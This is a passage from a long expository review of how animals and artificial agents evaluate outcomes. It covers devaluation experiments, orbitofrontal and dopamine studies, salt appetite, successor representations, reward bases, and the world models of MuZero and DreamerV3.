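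Still, the planner's pattern predicts behavior outside the two-step task. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, combined the task with a devaluation test. In their first experiment, 90 people alternated between two versions of the task, one for gold coins and one for silver, and paid one cent per choice. After 200 trials they learned that their container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worth nothing. They then made 20 more choices without seeing the results. The sensible response was to stop paying for chances to win the worthless coins.

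People whose earlier choices had shown more planning were better at stopping. Their tendency to repeat rewarded choices, the mark of caching, made no difference. A second experiment gave the same result. Its 95 participants chose between an action that usually led to the worthless coins and one that usually led to the other coins. Neither a poor understanding of the instructions nor a continued liking for the worthless coins explained the result.

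A fixed rule such as "after a win on blue, pick B" would not help anyone respond to a full container, so fixed rules alone are unlikely to explain why these people showed the planner's pattern. The result also suggests that habits appear where planning is weak, whether or not caching is strong, which would fit the theory that habits contain no values. But the evidence is correlational, and some people may have put more effort into both parts of the experiment.

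Collins and Cockburn argued in 2020 that dividing learning into model-based and model-free is too coarse, and that researchers too readily treat two algorithms as two parts of the mind. The agent that infers which screen is good supports their point. It has knowledge of the world that a simple caching agent lacks, but does not use that knowledge to predict the outcomes of its actions.

### Devaluation and the orbitofrontal cortex

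If the brain computes values from predicted outcomes, some part of it must represent how much each outcome is worth, and some part must compare the totals. Researchers have looked for both in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the brain just behind the eyes.

Much of the evidence comes from devaluation experiments with monkeys, reviewed in *The drive to strive* (Murray and Rudebeck, 2013). A monkey learns which object in each of 60 pairs hides food. Half of these objects hide one food and half hide another. The monkey then eats its fill of one food and chooses between objects that hide different foods. Healthy monkeys shift towards objects that hide the other food. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex go on choosing much as before, although their food preferences and willingness to work for food are intact. Damage to the amygdala has a similar effect.

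Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, used a drug to temporarily switch off parts of the orbitofrontal cortex in five monkeys. Switching off area 13, towards the back, impaired later choices if it was done before the monkeys ate their fill, but not after. Switching off area 11, further forward, impaired choices only if it was done after the meal. The researchers concluded that area 13 updates a food's worth and area 11 uses the new worth to choose. When the monkeys could see the foods themselves, they chose correctly in every condition. It is puzzling that switching off area 11 before the meal did not impair choices, because that dose was also meant to last through the choices that followed.

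The results in rats are different. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, damaged the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and then devalued a food by pairing it with illness. Rats with the damage that had learned to press a lever for the food pressed less, as healthy rats did. But when a cue predicted the food regardless of what the rats did, rats with the damage kept going to the food tray. They corrected this after a brief encounter with the food. The lever test, at least, does not seem to require this part of the rat's brain, although other researchers have disrupted performance on it under some conditions by inactivating areas further back.

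Researchers cannot tell from damage of this kind whether an animal has lost *V*(*o*), the worth of an outcome, or *Q*(*a*), the value of an action computed from *V*(*o*). Most tasks cannot separate the two either, because the animal chooses between the same items it learns about.

### Values for learning or values for choosing

*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) used a two-step task for rats to separate the values used in choosing from those used in learning. A rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice makes the left outcome port available 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and the other choice does the reverse. The rat must then enter the available outcome port to have a chance of getting water. The chance is 80% at one outcome port and 20% at the other, and these probabilities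 swap at unpredictable times. The rat therefore chooses between choice ports, whose values it has to compute, and learns about outcome ports, which it never chooses directly.

To fit the rats' behaviour, a model had to include planning, a tendency to repeat past choices, and two smaller biases. Adding cached values for the choice ports did not improve the fit. If the model is right, *V*(*o*) and *Q*(*a*) are the only reward predictions involved, and the researchers could estimate both on every trial.

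They recorded 477 units (single neurons or small clusters) in six rats. The activity of 170 units (36%) varied with the value of the outcome port the rat was visiting. Only 34 (7%) tracked the difference in value between the choice ports, which a rat needs in order to choose, and 61 (13%) tracked the value of the port it had chosen. All these signals were small. Even at its peak, outcome value explained less than 1% of the remaining variation in activity across all the units.

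To test what the signals do, the researchers silenced the region with light in nine rats on a small share of trials. When they silenced it while the rat was at the outcome port, the rat's next choice showed less planning. Silencing it from the end of the reward until the next choice had no detectable effect. The light had no effect on four control rats whose neurons did not respond to it.

The impairment removed the influence of earlier results but left the influence of the latest one intact. Suppose an outcome port has a remembered value of 0.9, the rat gets no water there, and the new value gives equal weight to memory and the latest result. The value should fall to 0.45. If the memory is unavailable and the rat starts from a neutral 0.5 instead, the value falls to 0.25.

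The rats showed this pattern. Silencing the region did not significantly change how much the latest result influenced the next choice, but it weakened the influence of the two results before it. In simulations, disrupting the choice itself weakened the influence of all past results, while disrupting the response to reward weakened only the influence of the latest. Miller and colleagues concluded that the region supplies expected outcome values to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, and that these values do not drive choice directly.

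So even in an animal that plans, reward trains a stored value, which appears to be kept separate in the brain from the values that decide the choice. Activity in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex reflects what the rat expects from the port it is visiting, but carries little information about which port it will choose next. This conclusion depends on the rats really planning, but their task has the same structure as the simplified version in which fixed rules can look like planning.

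### Comparing juices and mapping tasks

In monkeys, the orbitofrontal cortex does seem to take part in choosing. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, offered two monkeys different amounts of two juices, one offer after the other. A weak current in the region made the monkeys' choices less consistent when applied during the second offer, but not during the first. Since a monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, the researchers concluded that the current disrupted the comparison. The current during the second offer did not change how much of one juice the monkeys would trade for the other, or bias them towards the first or second offer. The monkeys also did not respond more slowly, make more errors or fall back on choosing the same side, so a loss of interest is an unlikely explanation.

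The two studies may disagree because they used different species, or because the monkeys chose between flavours while the rats worked only for water. But Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which rats chose between flavours and silencing the region did not affect established preferences. Silencing did stop the rats from adjusting after they had eaten one flavour beforehand, and from settling on a preference between flavours they had not seen together. The region may therefore matter whenever an animal revises its strategy. In the rat task this happens between trials, and in the juice task it might happen after the offers appear but before the monkey chooses. This explanation would reconcile much of the evidence, though no experiment has yet tested it on both tasks.

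Another theory holds that the region represents a *cognitive map* of a task's states and how one leads to another, which is close to a world model. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) contrasts this theory with the view that the region represents the values of options. The value theory does not easily explain why animals with damage to the region can still learn which objects bring reward, or why some neurons in it signal the current rule of a task. The map theory explains the rule signals, and brain scans of people have found signs of hidden task states in the region. But other brain areas represent such states too, and monkeys with extensive damage there have performed normally on a task that required tracking an unsignalled strategy.

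The rat recordings count against a narrow version of the map theory, in which the region represents the animal's belief about a hidden state. In that task, the hidden state is which outcome port is currently the good one. The rat's belief about this closely matches the difference in value between the choice ports, and the region's signal for that difference was weak and brief. However, the clearest evidence for hidden states in people comes from areas nearer the middle of the brain, which Miller and colleagues did not record. Barack also describes a partial compromise, in which the region sets and updates the values of states that other areas may represent. If so, values would be attached to the states in a world model without being part of its predictions.

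### Dopamine after a meal

The dopamine signal is also hard to assign to one kind of evaluation. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, trained rats to expect a food pellet after a tone and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The rats then had half an hour with unlimited pellets, unlimited ordinary chow, or no food. After the pellet meal, the dopamine response was already lower the first time the rats heard the tone. The tone had not yet led to another pellet, so a cached value could not have changed.

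Other results did not fit planning. A meal of chow reduced the response to the tone about as much as a meal of pellets, but if the animals were predicting pellets specifically, a meal of pellets should have reduced it more. The pellets themselves still produced as much dopamine as before the meal. The response to the tone recovered after only two more pairings with a pellet. The researchers concluded that the signal combines both mechanisms. A simpler possibility is that a full stomach reduces the response to any food cue, which would explain the immediate drop without any prediction of pellets.

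Brain scans from the human two-step task also suggest a mixture. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, reflected computed values as well as cached ones, although Daw and colleagues had expected it to follow errors in cached values alone. Computed values had a stronger influence in people whose choices showed more planning. The scans measure blood flow, so they cannot show that dopamine was responsible. But Daw and colleagues suggest that prediction errors based on a world model could help train an actor, which would then repeat the planner's recommendations without planning again, much as the trained policy of Gao and colleagues did in the text game.

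## Values stored by type of outcome and reweighted by need

As hunger, thirst and other needs change during the day, so does the worth of different outcomes. A planner can adjust by looking up the current worth of each outcome it predicts. A method that needs less computation would be to store separately how much food, water or salt an action tends to bring, and to weight these amounts by what the body currently lacks. An animal that did this could adjust to a new need at once, without working through a chain of predictions. In one well-known experiment, rats adjusted at once to a need they had never felt before, but in another they failed to adjust to ordinary thirst.

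### Salt water and sugar water

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, worked with 12 rats that had never been seriously short of salt. From time to time a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

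After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Five days later, with their sodium levels back to normal, the rats had partly lost their attraction to the salt lever.

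A cached value cannot explain this, because every experience with the salt lever had been bad and the rats had not yet tasted salt in their new state. The state may not have been completely new to them, since a rat may at some time have been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food. Robinson and Berridge also note that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive, but that would not explain why they ignored the third lever.

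In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005), Stouffer and White found a similar effect with places. Their rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days. When the researchers later let them choose between the empty compartments, rats short of sodium preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. The preferences switched when the researchers reversed the rats' needs.

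Experiments with thirst gave a different result. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, describe experiments by Dickinson and Dawson in which hungry rats worked a lever and a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The rats were then made thirsty instead of hungry and tested without rewards. Rats whose lever had produced sugar water pressed it more than rats whose lever had produced pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty, even though sugar water is worth more than dry pellets to a thirsty rat. An animal has to consume a reward in a given bodily state to learn what it is worth in that state, a process Dickinson and Dawson called *incentive learning*.

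Lopez and colleagues tested whether the same holds when a need becomes weaker. They let 32 rats drink a flavoured solution, half of them while thirsty and half after free access to water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. In the final test, again without rewards, half of each group was thirsty and half was not. The table gives presses in the test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

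| State when first given the solution | Tested thirsty | Tested not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

Rats that had only drunk the solution while thirsty did not press less when their thirst was gone. Their 107% looks like an increase, but it did not differ reliably from the thirsty rats' results. Only the rats that had tried the solution when they were not thirsty pressed less. Once the lever delivered the solution again, rats that were not thirsty worked less for it, relative to their earlier rate, which shows that it was worth less to them.

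In a further experiment, 36 rats used a lever and a chain that produced different solutions. Each rat had tried one solution while thirsty and the other when not thirsty. Once their thirst was satisfied, the rats cut back on the action that had produced the solution they had tried when not thirsty. So they knew which action led to which solution, but they didn't know what the other solution was worth when they weren't thirsty. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found the same need for experience when they made hungry rats less hungry, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

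One difference between the experiments is that the salt lever was only a signal, and the salt water came whatever the rat did. Psychologists call learning about such signals *Pavlovian*, and learning which actions bring rewards *instrumental*. According to *Motivational control of goal directed action*, a signal can motivate an animal in a new bodily state even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that state, but working for an outcome depends on having had that experience, which is called incentive learning. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain what mechanism produces it.

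### What a planner would have to know

A planner can value a signal with the same sum as an action, except that each outcome's worth, *U*, now depends on the bodily state *b*:

$$V(\text{signal}, b) = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{signal})\,U(o, b)$$

The rats could learn from training that the lever predicts an intense taste of salt. But they also needed a positive value for *U*(salt, short of sodium), and they had no past experience from which to learn one.

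Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, nevertheless argue that the rats must have used a kind of model. The new attraction applied only to the salt lever, so the rats must have stored something about what the lever predicted as well as how bad it had been. Dayan and Berridge compare a planner's predictions to a tree whose leaves are outcomes with their values. The rats' memories contained no leaf for "nice saltiness", so the brain must have created one when it needed it. They leave open how.

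The model could be very simple. Dayan and Berridge discuss the possibility, suggested by Pavlov, that a signal comes to activate some of the brain areas that respond to the outcome. The lever would then evoke saltiness, and a brain in need of sodium would react to it much as it would to real salt. Most of the rats did lick their lips or paws near the end of the lever's presentation, as rats do when something tastes good. This mechanism might not need the cerebral cortex, because in an experiment the paper cites, rats without a neocortex still adjusted what they had learned when they developed a new appetite for salt.

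Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training can make the predicted outcome less specific, so that an animal which once expected watermelon comes to expect only something juicy and pleasant. If watermelon then makes it ill, this vaguer expectation still motivates it, because the expectation lacks the detail the animal needs to notice that the outcome has lost its value. If so, failing a devaluation test is weaker evidence for cached values than it seems, since the animal may still be predicting an outcome. No experiment they cite distinguishes this possibility from a true habit, though they propose some that could.

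Dayan and Berridge take up a different explanation for the thirsty rats, which Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested in 2005. The planner might already rate sugar water as good for thirst, but with high uncertainty because the state is unfamiliar. The cached value does not reflect the change of state, so its uncertainty stays low and it controls behaviour. Drinking sugar water while thirsty reduces the planner's uncertainty, so the planner takes control. This would explain why experience before the training was enough. But Dickinson and Dawson trained their rats with two actions and two rewards, which usually keeps behaviour goal-directed, so it is less clear that a cached value should have been in control.

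### Scaling a stored value

Another explanation starts from a stored value and lets the body change its effect. *Incentive salience* is the quality that makes a signal attractive and draws an animal towards it. Berridge and others call it "wanting", to distinguish it from the pleasure of the reward and from the animal's expectation of that pleasure. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, add a factor κ to the formula for temporal-difference learning, which represents the current state of the body and brain:

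$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \tilde r = \kappa\, r_t \;\;\text{or}\;\; \tilde r = r_t + \log\kappa$$

When κ is 1, the formula gives the learned value. A relevant need raises κ above 1, and satisfying the need lowers it below 1. The stored value stays the same, so the animal does not have to relearn it when the need passes.

Multiplying by κ works for a reward that is merely worth more to a hungry animal, but not for the salt lever. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −1.3, which Zhang and colleagues use for an unpleasant taste in their simulations. With κ = 5, multiplication gives −6.5, so the rat should avoid the lever more strongly. Adding log κ instead gives −1.3 + log 5, or about 0.3, so the rat approaches. A negative κ would also make −1.3 positive, but it would reverse the animal's preferences among several salt solutions, making the worst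 one the best, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

They support the model with recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. In rats with normal sodium levels, neurons there responded strongly to a tone that predicted sugar, but not to one that predicted very salty water. When the rats were short of sodium for the first time, the neurons responded at least as strongly to the salt tone, even though the rats had not tasted salt again. The researchers found no increase for the sugar tone or for a tone that predicted nothing.

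In another experiment, a first signal was followed by a second and then by sugar. Amphetamine, or lasting brain changes from earlier doses, mainly increased the response to the second signal. The first signal carried the most new information about the reward, so a response that reflected only learning should have been strongest there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the drug amplified wanting. They think something similar happens in addiction, where a signal can trigger intense wanting for a drug that the person does not expect to enjoy. A mechanism that quickly adjusts values to real needs can therefore also make them wrong, because a drug can change κ when the body needs nothing.

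The formula describes the change in the rats' behaviour better than it explains it. Zhang and colleagues assume a separate κ for each appetite, so that a shortage of sodium raises the value of signals for salt but not for sugar. To apply the right κ, the brain needs information about which signals predict salt, and a single cached number does not contain it. Dayan and Berridge make the related criticism that the model gives the size of the change but not how the brain could compute it.

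### Storing which states follow

An agent can keep the missing information without planning. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the *successor representation*, a table that stores, for each state, how often the agent expects to visit every other state from there, with later visits discounted:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Bigr], \qquad V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

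The symbol **1** equals 1 when the agent is in state *s′* and 0 otherwise, and *R*(*s′*) is the current reward for being there. To get a state's value, the agent multiplies the expected number of visits to each *s′* by *R*(*s′*) and adds up the results. It does not need to look ahead step by step, because the table already combines the steps.

The agent can learn the table with the same kind of rule that trains cached values. After moving from *s* to *s*⁺, it changes each entry by a fraction α of the error:

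$$M(s,s') \leftarrow M(s,s') + \alpha\bigl[\mathbf{1}(s=s') + \gamma M(s^{+},s') - M(s,s')\bigr]$$

The error measures surprise about which states follow, and reward does not enter into it.

Suppose the states that matter in the box with the lever and the chain are eating pellets and drinking sugar water. After training without discounting, the lever's entries are 1 for pellets and 0 for sugar water, and the chain's are 0 and 1. If the reward is 10 for pellets and 6 for sugar water, the lever is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 6 = 10 and the chain is worth 6. If illness makes pellets worthless, the animal changes the pellet reward from 10 to 0. The lever's value is then 0, and the animal pulls the chain on its next visit, as a planner would.

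When someone swaps the contents of the trays, the rewards for pellets and sugar water stay at 10 and 6 and the table still links the lever to pellets, so the lever keeps its value of 10. If the learning rate is 0.2 and the press and its outcome count as one step, one press changes the lever's entries to 0.8 for pellets and 0.2 for sugar water. The lever's value then falls as slowly as an ordinary cached value, and likewise never drops below the 6 stored for the chain.

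The changes an animal can adjust to also depend on which states its table lists. Suppose it lists the left and right trays instead of the two foods. An animal that sees the swap can then lower the reward for the left tray to 6 and raise the reward for the right tray to 10, and it will choose the chain at once. But this animal would make the old mistake if someone rewired the lever to open the right tray, because the table can adjust to changes in what its states are worth but not to changes in the paths between them.

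Momennejad and colleagues looked for this asymmetry in people in 2017. Participants first learned two chains of three states, each ending in a different amount of money. They then started from the middle of each chain and encountered one of two changes. In one condition, the two final states had swapped rewards. In the other, the rewards were the same, but each middle state now led to the other chain's final state. Participants then chose between the two starting states, which they had not revisited.

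The better starting state had changed in both conditions, so a planner should switch in both. A person with only cached values should switch in neither, because the new experience did not include the starting states. A person with a successor representation should switch when the rewards changed but not when the paths did. Participants adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed paths, as a successor representation predicts. But they also adjusted somewhat to changed paths, which suggests that they combined a successor representation with planning or something similar.

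The table itself can become very large, because it has an entry for every pair of states. *Successor features*, which Barreto and colleagues developed for artificial agents, replace the states with a shorter list of features, such as how much food or water a state contains. The agent learns the expected discounted amount ψ of each feature *i* and multiplies it by a weight *w* for what that feature is worth now:

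$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i \psi_i(s,a)\,w_i$$

This works for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. If reward depends on something the features leave out, changing the weights cannot account for it.

### A separate value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain does something of this kind with a few rewards that matter for survival. They start from the observation that fruit flies adjust their behaviour to bodily needs even though they have no cortex, so the mechanism should not require elaborate planning. In their model, the total reward is a sum of different kinds of reward, each with a weight *m* for the animal's current need. The animal learns a separate value for each kind:

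$$r(s) = \sum_i m_i r_i(s), \qquad \delta_i = r_i(s) + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s), \qquad V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

Each *V*ᵢ is an ordinary cached value with its own prediction error. The animal applies the weights when it chooses. Mathematically, the *V*ᵢ are successor features in which each feature is a kind of reward.

For the lever and the chain, the animal can store a value for food and a value for drink:

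| Action | Food value | Drink value | Total with both weights at 1 | Total with food weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Chain | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the weight on food falls to zero, the animal immediately prefers the chain. Reweighting handles a change in hunger very well, but it handles illness less precisely, because the illness made only the pellets worthless and the new weight makes *all* food worthless. An animal with another lever for cheese would stop pressing that one too. Adams and Dickinson's rats had an aversion to one food and not to another, so they must have stored more about each outcome than that it was food.

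After the swap, the animal still has a food value of 10 stored for the lever and a drink value of 6 for the chain. Its needs have not changed, so reweighting changes nothing and the animal keeps pressing the lever. The stored values do not record which tray the food came from, so watching the trays does not help either, and only new experience can correct them.

The method needs little memory. Millidge and colleagues demonstrate it with an agent that wanders at random on a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward. The agent needs 36 numbers for each kind, or 108 in total, while a full successor table for the grid has 36 × 36 = 1,296 entries. When one reward keeps its full worth, another loses half and the third becomes worthless, the agent gets its new values by changing only two weights. Millidge and colleagues report that the method does about as well as the successor representation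 on their tasks.

However, the new total is correct only for the way the agent behaved while it was learning. Suppose a corridor leads to a second choice between food and water, and a hungry animal has always taken the food. Its stored water value for the corridor will be zero, even though there is water at the end. When the animal becomes thirsty, no weight on water can make the corridor attractive. The successor representation has the same weakness. Barreto and colleagues reduced the problem by storing the features for several policies and evaluating each action with the policy that gives it the highest value under the current weights.

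The evidence that brains store values this way is still thin. The model predicts that some dopamine neurons respond more to one kind of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues know of only one published study that recorded individual dopamine neurons while signals predicted different kinds of reward. It gave two monkeys various juices, but only one monkey also received food, and recordings of just 19 neurons were available from that monkey. Some of these neurons responded most to signals for banana, some responded most to signals for juice, and some followed the overall value of the reward. Millidge and colleagues call this test preliminary. The recordings at most suggest that the brain learns separate values, and they can't show that it reweights those values by need when it chooses.

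Robke and colleagues found that a meal of chow lowered rats' dopamine response to a tone that signaled pellets. This partly fits the model, since eating any food could lower a single weight on food. But a lower weight should also have reduced the response to the pellets themselves, and that response did not fall.

The experiments on incentive learning are a more serious problem for this account. A hungry rat that drinks sugar water should store the drink's value as water whether or not it is thirsty. When the rat later becomes thirsty, the weight on water should rise, which should raise the value of the lever that produced sugar water. Dickinson and Dawson's rats showed no such effect unless they had drunk sugar water while thirsty. If brains keep separate values for food, water and salt, these may guide an animal's approach to signals without controlling how often it presses a lever.

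### An evolved rule and a learned prediction

The two experiments would be consistent with each other if a new need could change a value in two different ways. In one, the brain has learned from experience that sugar water is good during thirst, and its value function takes thirst as an input. This requires past experience of the outcome in the relevant state.

The other route goes through innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Other parts of the brain learn to predict particular bodily events, such as the taste of salt or nausea, and send these predictions to the innate circuits. When a rat is deprived of salt, its prediction of salt stays the same, but the circuits now respond to that prediction as good, even if the rat has never tasted salt while deprived.

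On this hypothesis, the salt lever triggered the innate circuits because the prediction of salt was strong and immediate. The lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water arrived as the lever withdrew. A rat that presses a lever for sugar water still has to walk to the tray and open a flap before it can drink. If predictions of bodily events fade quickly with delay and distraction, they may be too weak when the rat is at the lever for the innate circuits to respond. General value predictions would extend to earlier steps, but they depend on what the animal has already experienced.

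There is some evidence that incentive learning matters more for actions further from the food. In experiments that Balleine published in 1992, rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap of the food tray. They had never eaten the food while full, so opening the flap did not seem to require incentive learning. The smell of food near the flap might explain this, but later work also found that experience mattered more for actions further from the food. Dickinson noticed a similar effect in himself on holiday in Sicily. After a day of watermelon and too much wine ended in vomiting, he set out the next morning to find more watermelon, and felt sick only when he came close to the stalls.

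Salt does not seem to be a special case that makes a lever attractive at any distance. Dickinson and Nicholas reported in 1983 that newly salt-deprived rats pressed a lever more if they had encountered salt water in the box, but about equally whether the lever or something else had delivered it. Being in the box may have made the rats expect salt and so encouraged whatever they were doing, without making the lever itself more valuable. Still, experiments have not directly tested the two routes against the alternatives, and the salt result could also come from learning if the rats had earlier experienced a mild salt shortage.

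What an innate rule might compute is easier to specify. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, define reward as movement towards the body's ideal level of sodium. Without two parameters that bend the curve, their rule is:

$$r = |h^{*} - h| - |h^{*} - (h + \hat K)|$$

Here *h*\* is the ideal level, *h* the current level and *K̂* the amount of sodium the animal expects from the taste. Suppose the ideal level is 10 and a drink adds 3. At a level of 4, the drink reduces the shortfall from 6 to 3, so its reward is 3. At a level of 10, the same drink takes the animal 3 above the ideal, so its reward is −3. The same rule can therefore make the same taste good or bad, depending on the animal's current level.

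Dopamine responses in mice follow a similar pattern. In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) gave mice single drops of water or salt water. When the mice were thirsty, their dopamine activity rose for water, but for very salty water it rose briefly and then fell below baseline. When the same mice were short of salt, it rose for salt water and fell for plain water. These mice were tasting the liquids, so the result shows how need changes the reward itself. Rats approached the salt lever before tasting anything, so the brain must also apply such a rule to a *predicted* taste. The model of Duriez and colleagues does not do this when choosing, because it stores a value for each action and changes that value only after the action.

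The rats' new evaluation of the lever thus probably came from both a learned association between the lever and salt and an inherited rule that salt is good for an animal that lacks it. A better world model would have predicted the taste more accurately, but would not by itself have made it attractive. An artificial agent facing a new need would also require a scoring rule that already covers that need, such as the hard-wired cost in LeCun's design.

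An inherited rule can also be wrong, because it depends on what the animal can sense. Lithium chloride activates the same taste fibres as ordinary salt. Duriez and colleagues recount that rats short of sodium, with no experience of lithium, drink lithium chloride as readily as the salt they need, although it does not restore their sodium.

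## World models with evaluation built in

In some artificial agents, predictions and evaluations are harder to separate than in most of the cases discussed so far. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns its world model by predicting rewards and values, and an active inference agent's model includes its preferences from the start. Researchers have also extracted world models from agents that store only a policy or a value function.

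### Predicting only what matters for value

A world model with limited capacity cannot reproduce everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that its designers should spend that capacity on the quantities that planning uses. A planner repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, an average over actions and their outcomes, to some estimate *v* of how good each state is:

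$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\bigl[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\bigr]$$

Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and a given set of functions *v* if they produce the same result for every pairing of a policy with a function, even if they differ in every other way.

Suppose the box with the lever and the chain could also contain cheese, which the animal values at 10, the same as pellets. The lever brings pellets, but the animal's model predicts cheese. The model still gives the lever the correct value of 10, so it is equivalent to the true model for this value function. Illness then makes pellets worthless to the animal but doesn't change the value of cheese. The true model now gives the lever a value of 0, but the animal's model still gives it 10, so the animal keeps pressing. Only a model that distinguishes pellets from cheese is equivalent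 to the true one both before and after the illness.

Each policy or value function that a model has to work for can rule out some wrong models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the agent can represent the true model, enough policies and value functions together rule out all the others. In a finite world with known rewards, this takes as many independent value functions as there are states and as many independent policies as there are actions.

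World models are usually trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that this training ignores the model's purpose, so the model may include irrelevant aspects of the environment. This training can also miss a value-equivalent model that the agent could have represented. In experiments with a four-room maze, a catching game and a pole balanced on a cart, Grimm and colleagues got better policies from models trained for value equivalence, especially when the models were small.

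### MuZero's model

MuZero is the best-known program of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with three parts. The first turns the observations so far, such as a screen image or the board, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy.

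To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of predicted futures, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. The policy guides which branches the search tries first, and the value function scores the position where each simulation stops. The more often the search visits an action, the more likely MuZero is to choose it.

During training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, feeds the real actions through its model for *K* = 5 steps, and compares the predictions with what happened. Apart from a penalty on large parameters, the loss is:

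$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[\,\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},\, r_t^k) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k},\, v_t^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\, p_t^k)\Bigr]$$

The first term compares the real reward *u* with the predicted reward *r*. The second compares the predicted value *v* with a target *z*. In board games *z* is the final result, and in Atari games it is several steps of real reward plus the search's estimate of what comes after. The third term compares the predicted policy *p* with the policy π that the search produced.

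MuZero's training loss has no term for predicting the next screen or board position. The model's hidden state need not match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen or board. MuZero still played Go, chess and shogi as well as its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules.

An animal that learned like MuZero could have identical hidden states for pellets and cheese if the two foods led to the same rewards and choices. It would then make the mistake in the example above, even though it looks ahead every time it acts.

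In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close the program comes to true value equivalence. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions earned. Predictions for short sequences were almost perfect, but errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's own behaviour, and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

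He and colleagues also tested what the model contributes to planning. They replaced the value function's scores with random play inside the model and removed the policy's suggestions from the search. Planning then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout, and did much worse in the pole task than planning with the true rules. When they restored the policy's suggestions, planning worked again, but it improved only modestly on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks and not at all in Breakout. They conclude that the policy not only speeds up the search but also steers it towards actions for which the model is accurate.

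This is a serious weakness if the point of a world model is to cope with change. After a change, the best action may be one that the agent rarely took, and MuZero's model is least reliable for such actions. The tests covered a basic version of MuZero on three fairly simple tasks, and Schrittwieser and colleagues had a more encouraging result in Go. MuZero's search did as well there as a search with the real rules, even when it ran for about 100 times as long as in training, although the policy guided the search in that test too.

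### Dreamer's model

The Dreamer programs learn to predict what they will observe. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* describes DreamerV3, whose world model learns to reconstruct each observation from its internal variables and to predict the next variables and the reward. The critic learns mainly from imagined trajectories and to a lesser extent from recorded ones. When DreamerV3 acts, it follows its actor without looking ahead.

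DreamerV3's model learns from reward, and its developers measured how much this matters. On 14 tasks, they blocked either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the model's internal variables. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. The model's usefulness therefore comes mostly from predicting observations, which do not depend on the agent's goal.

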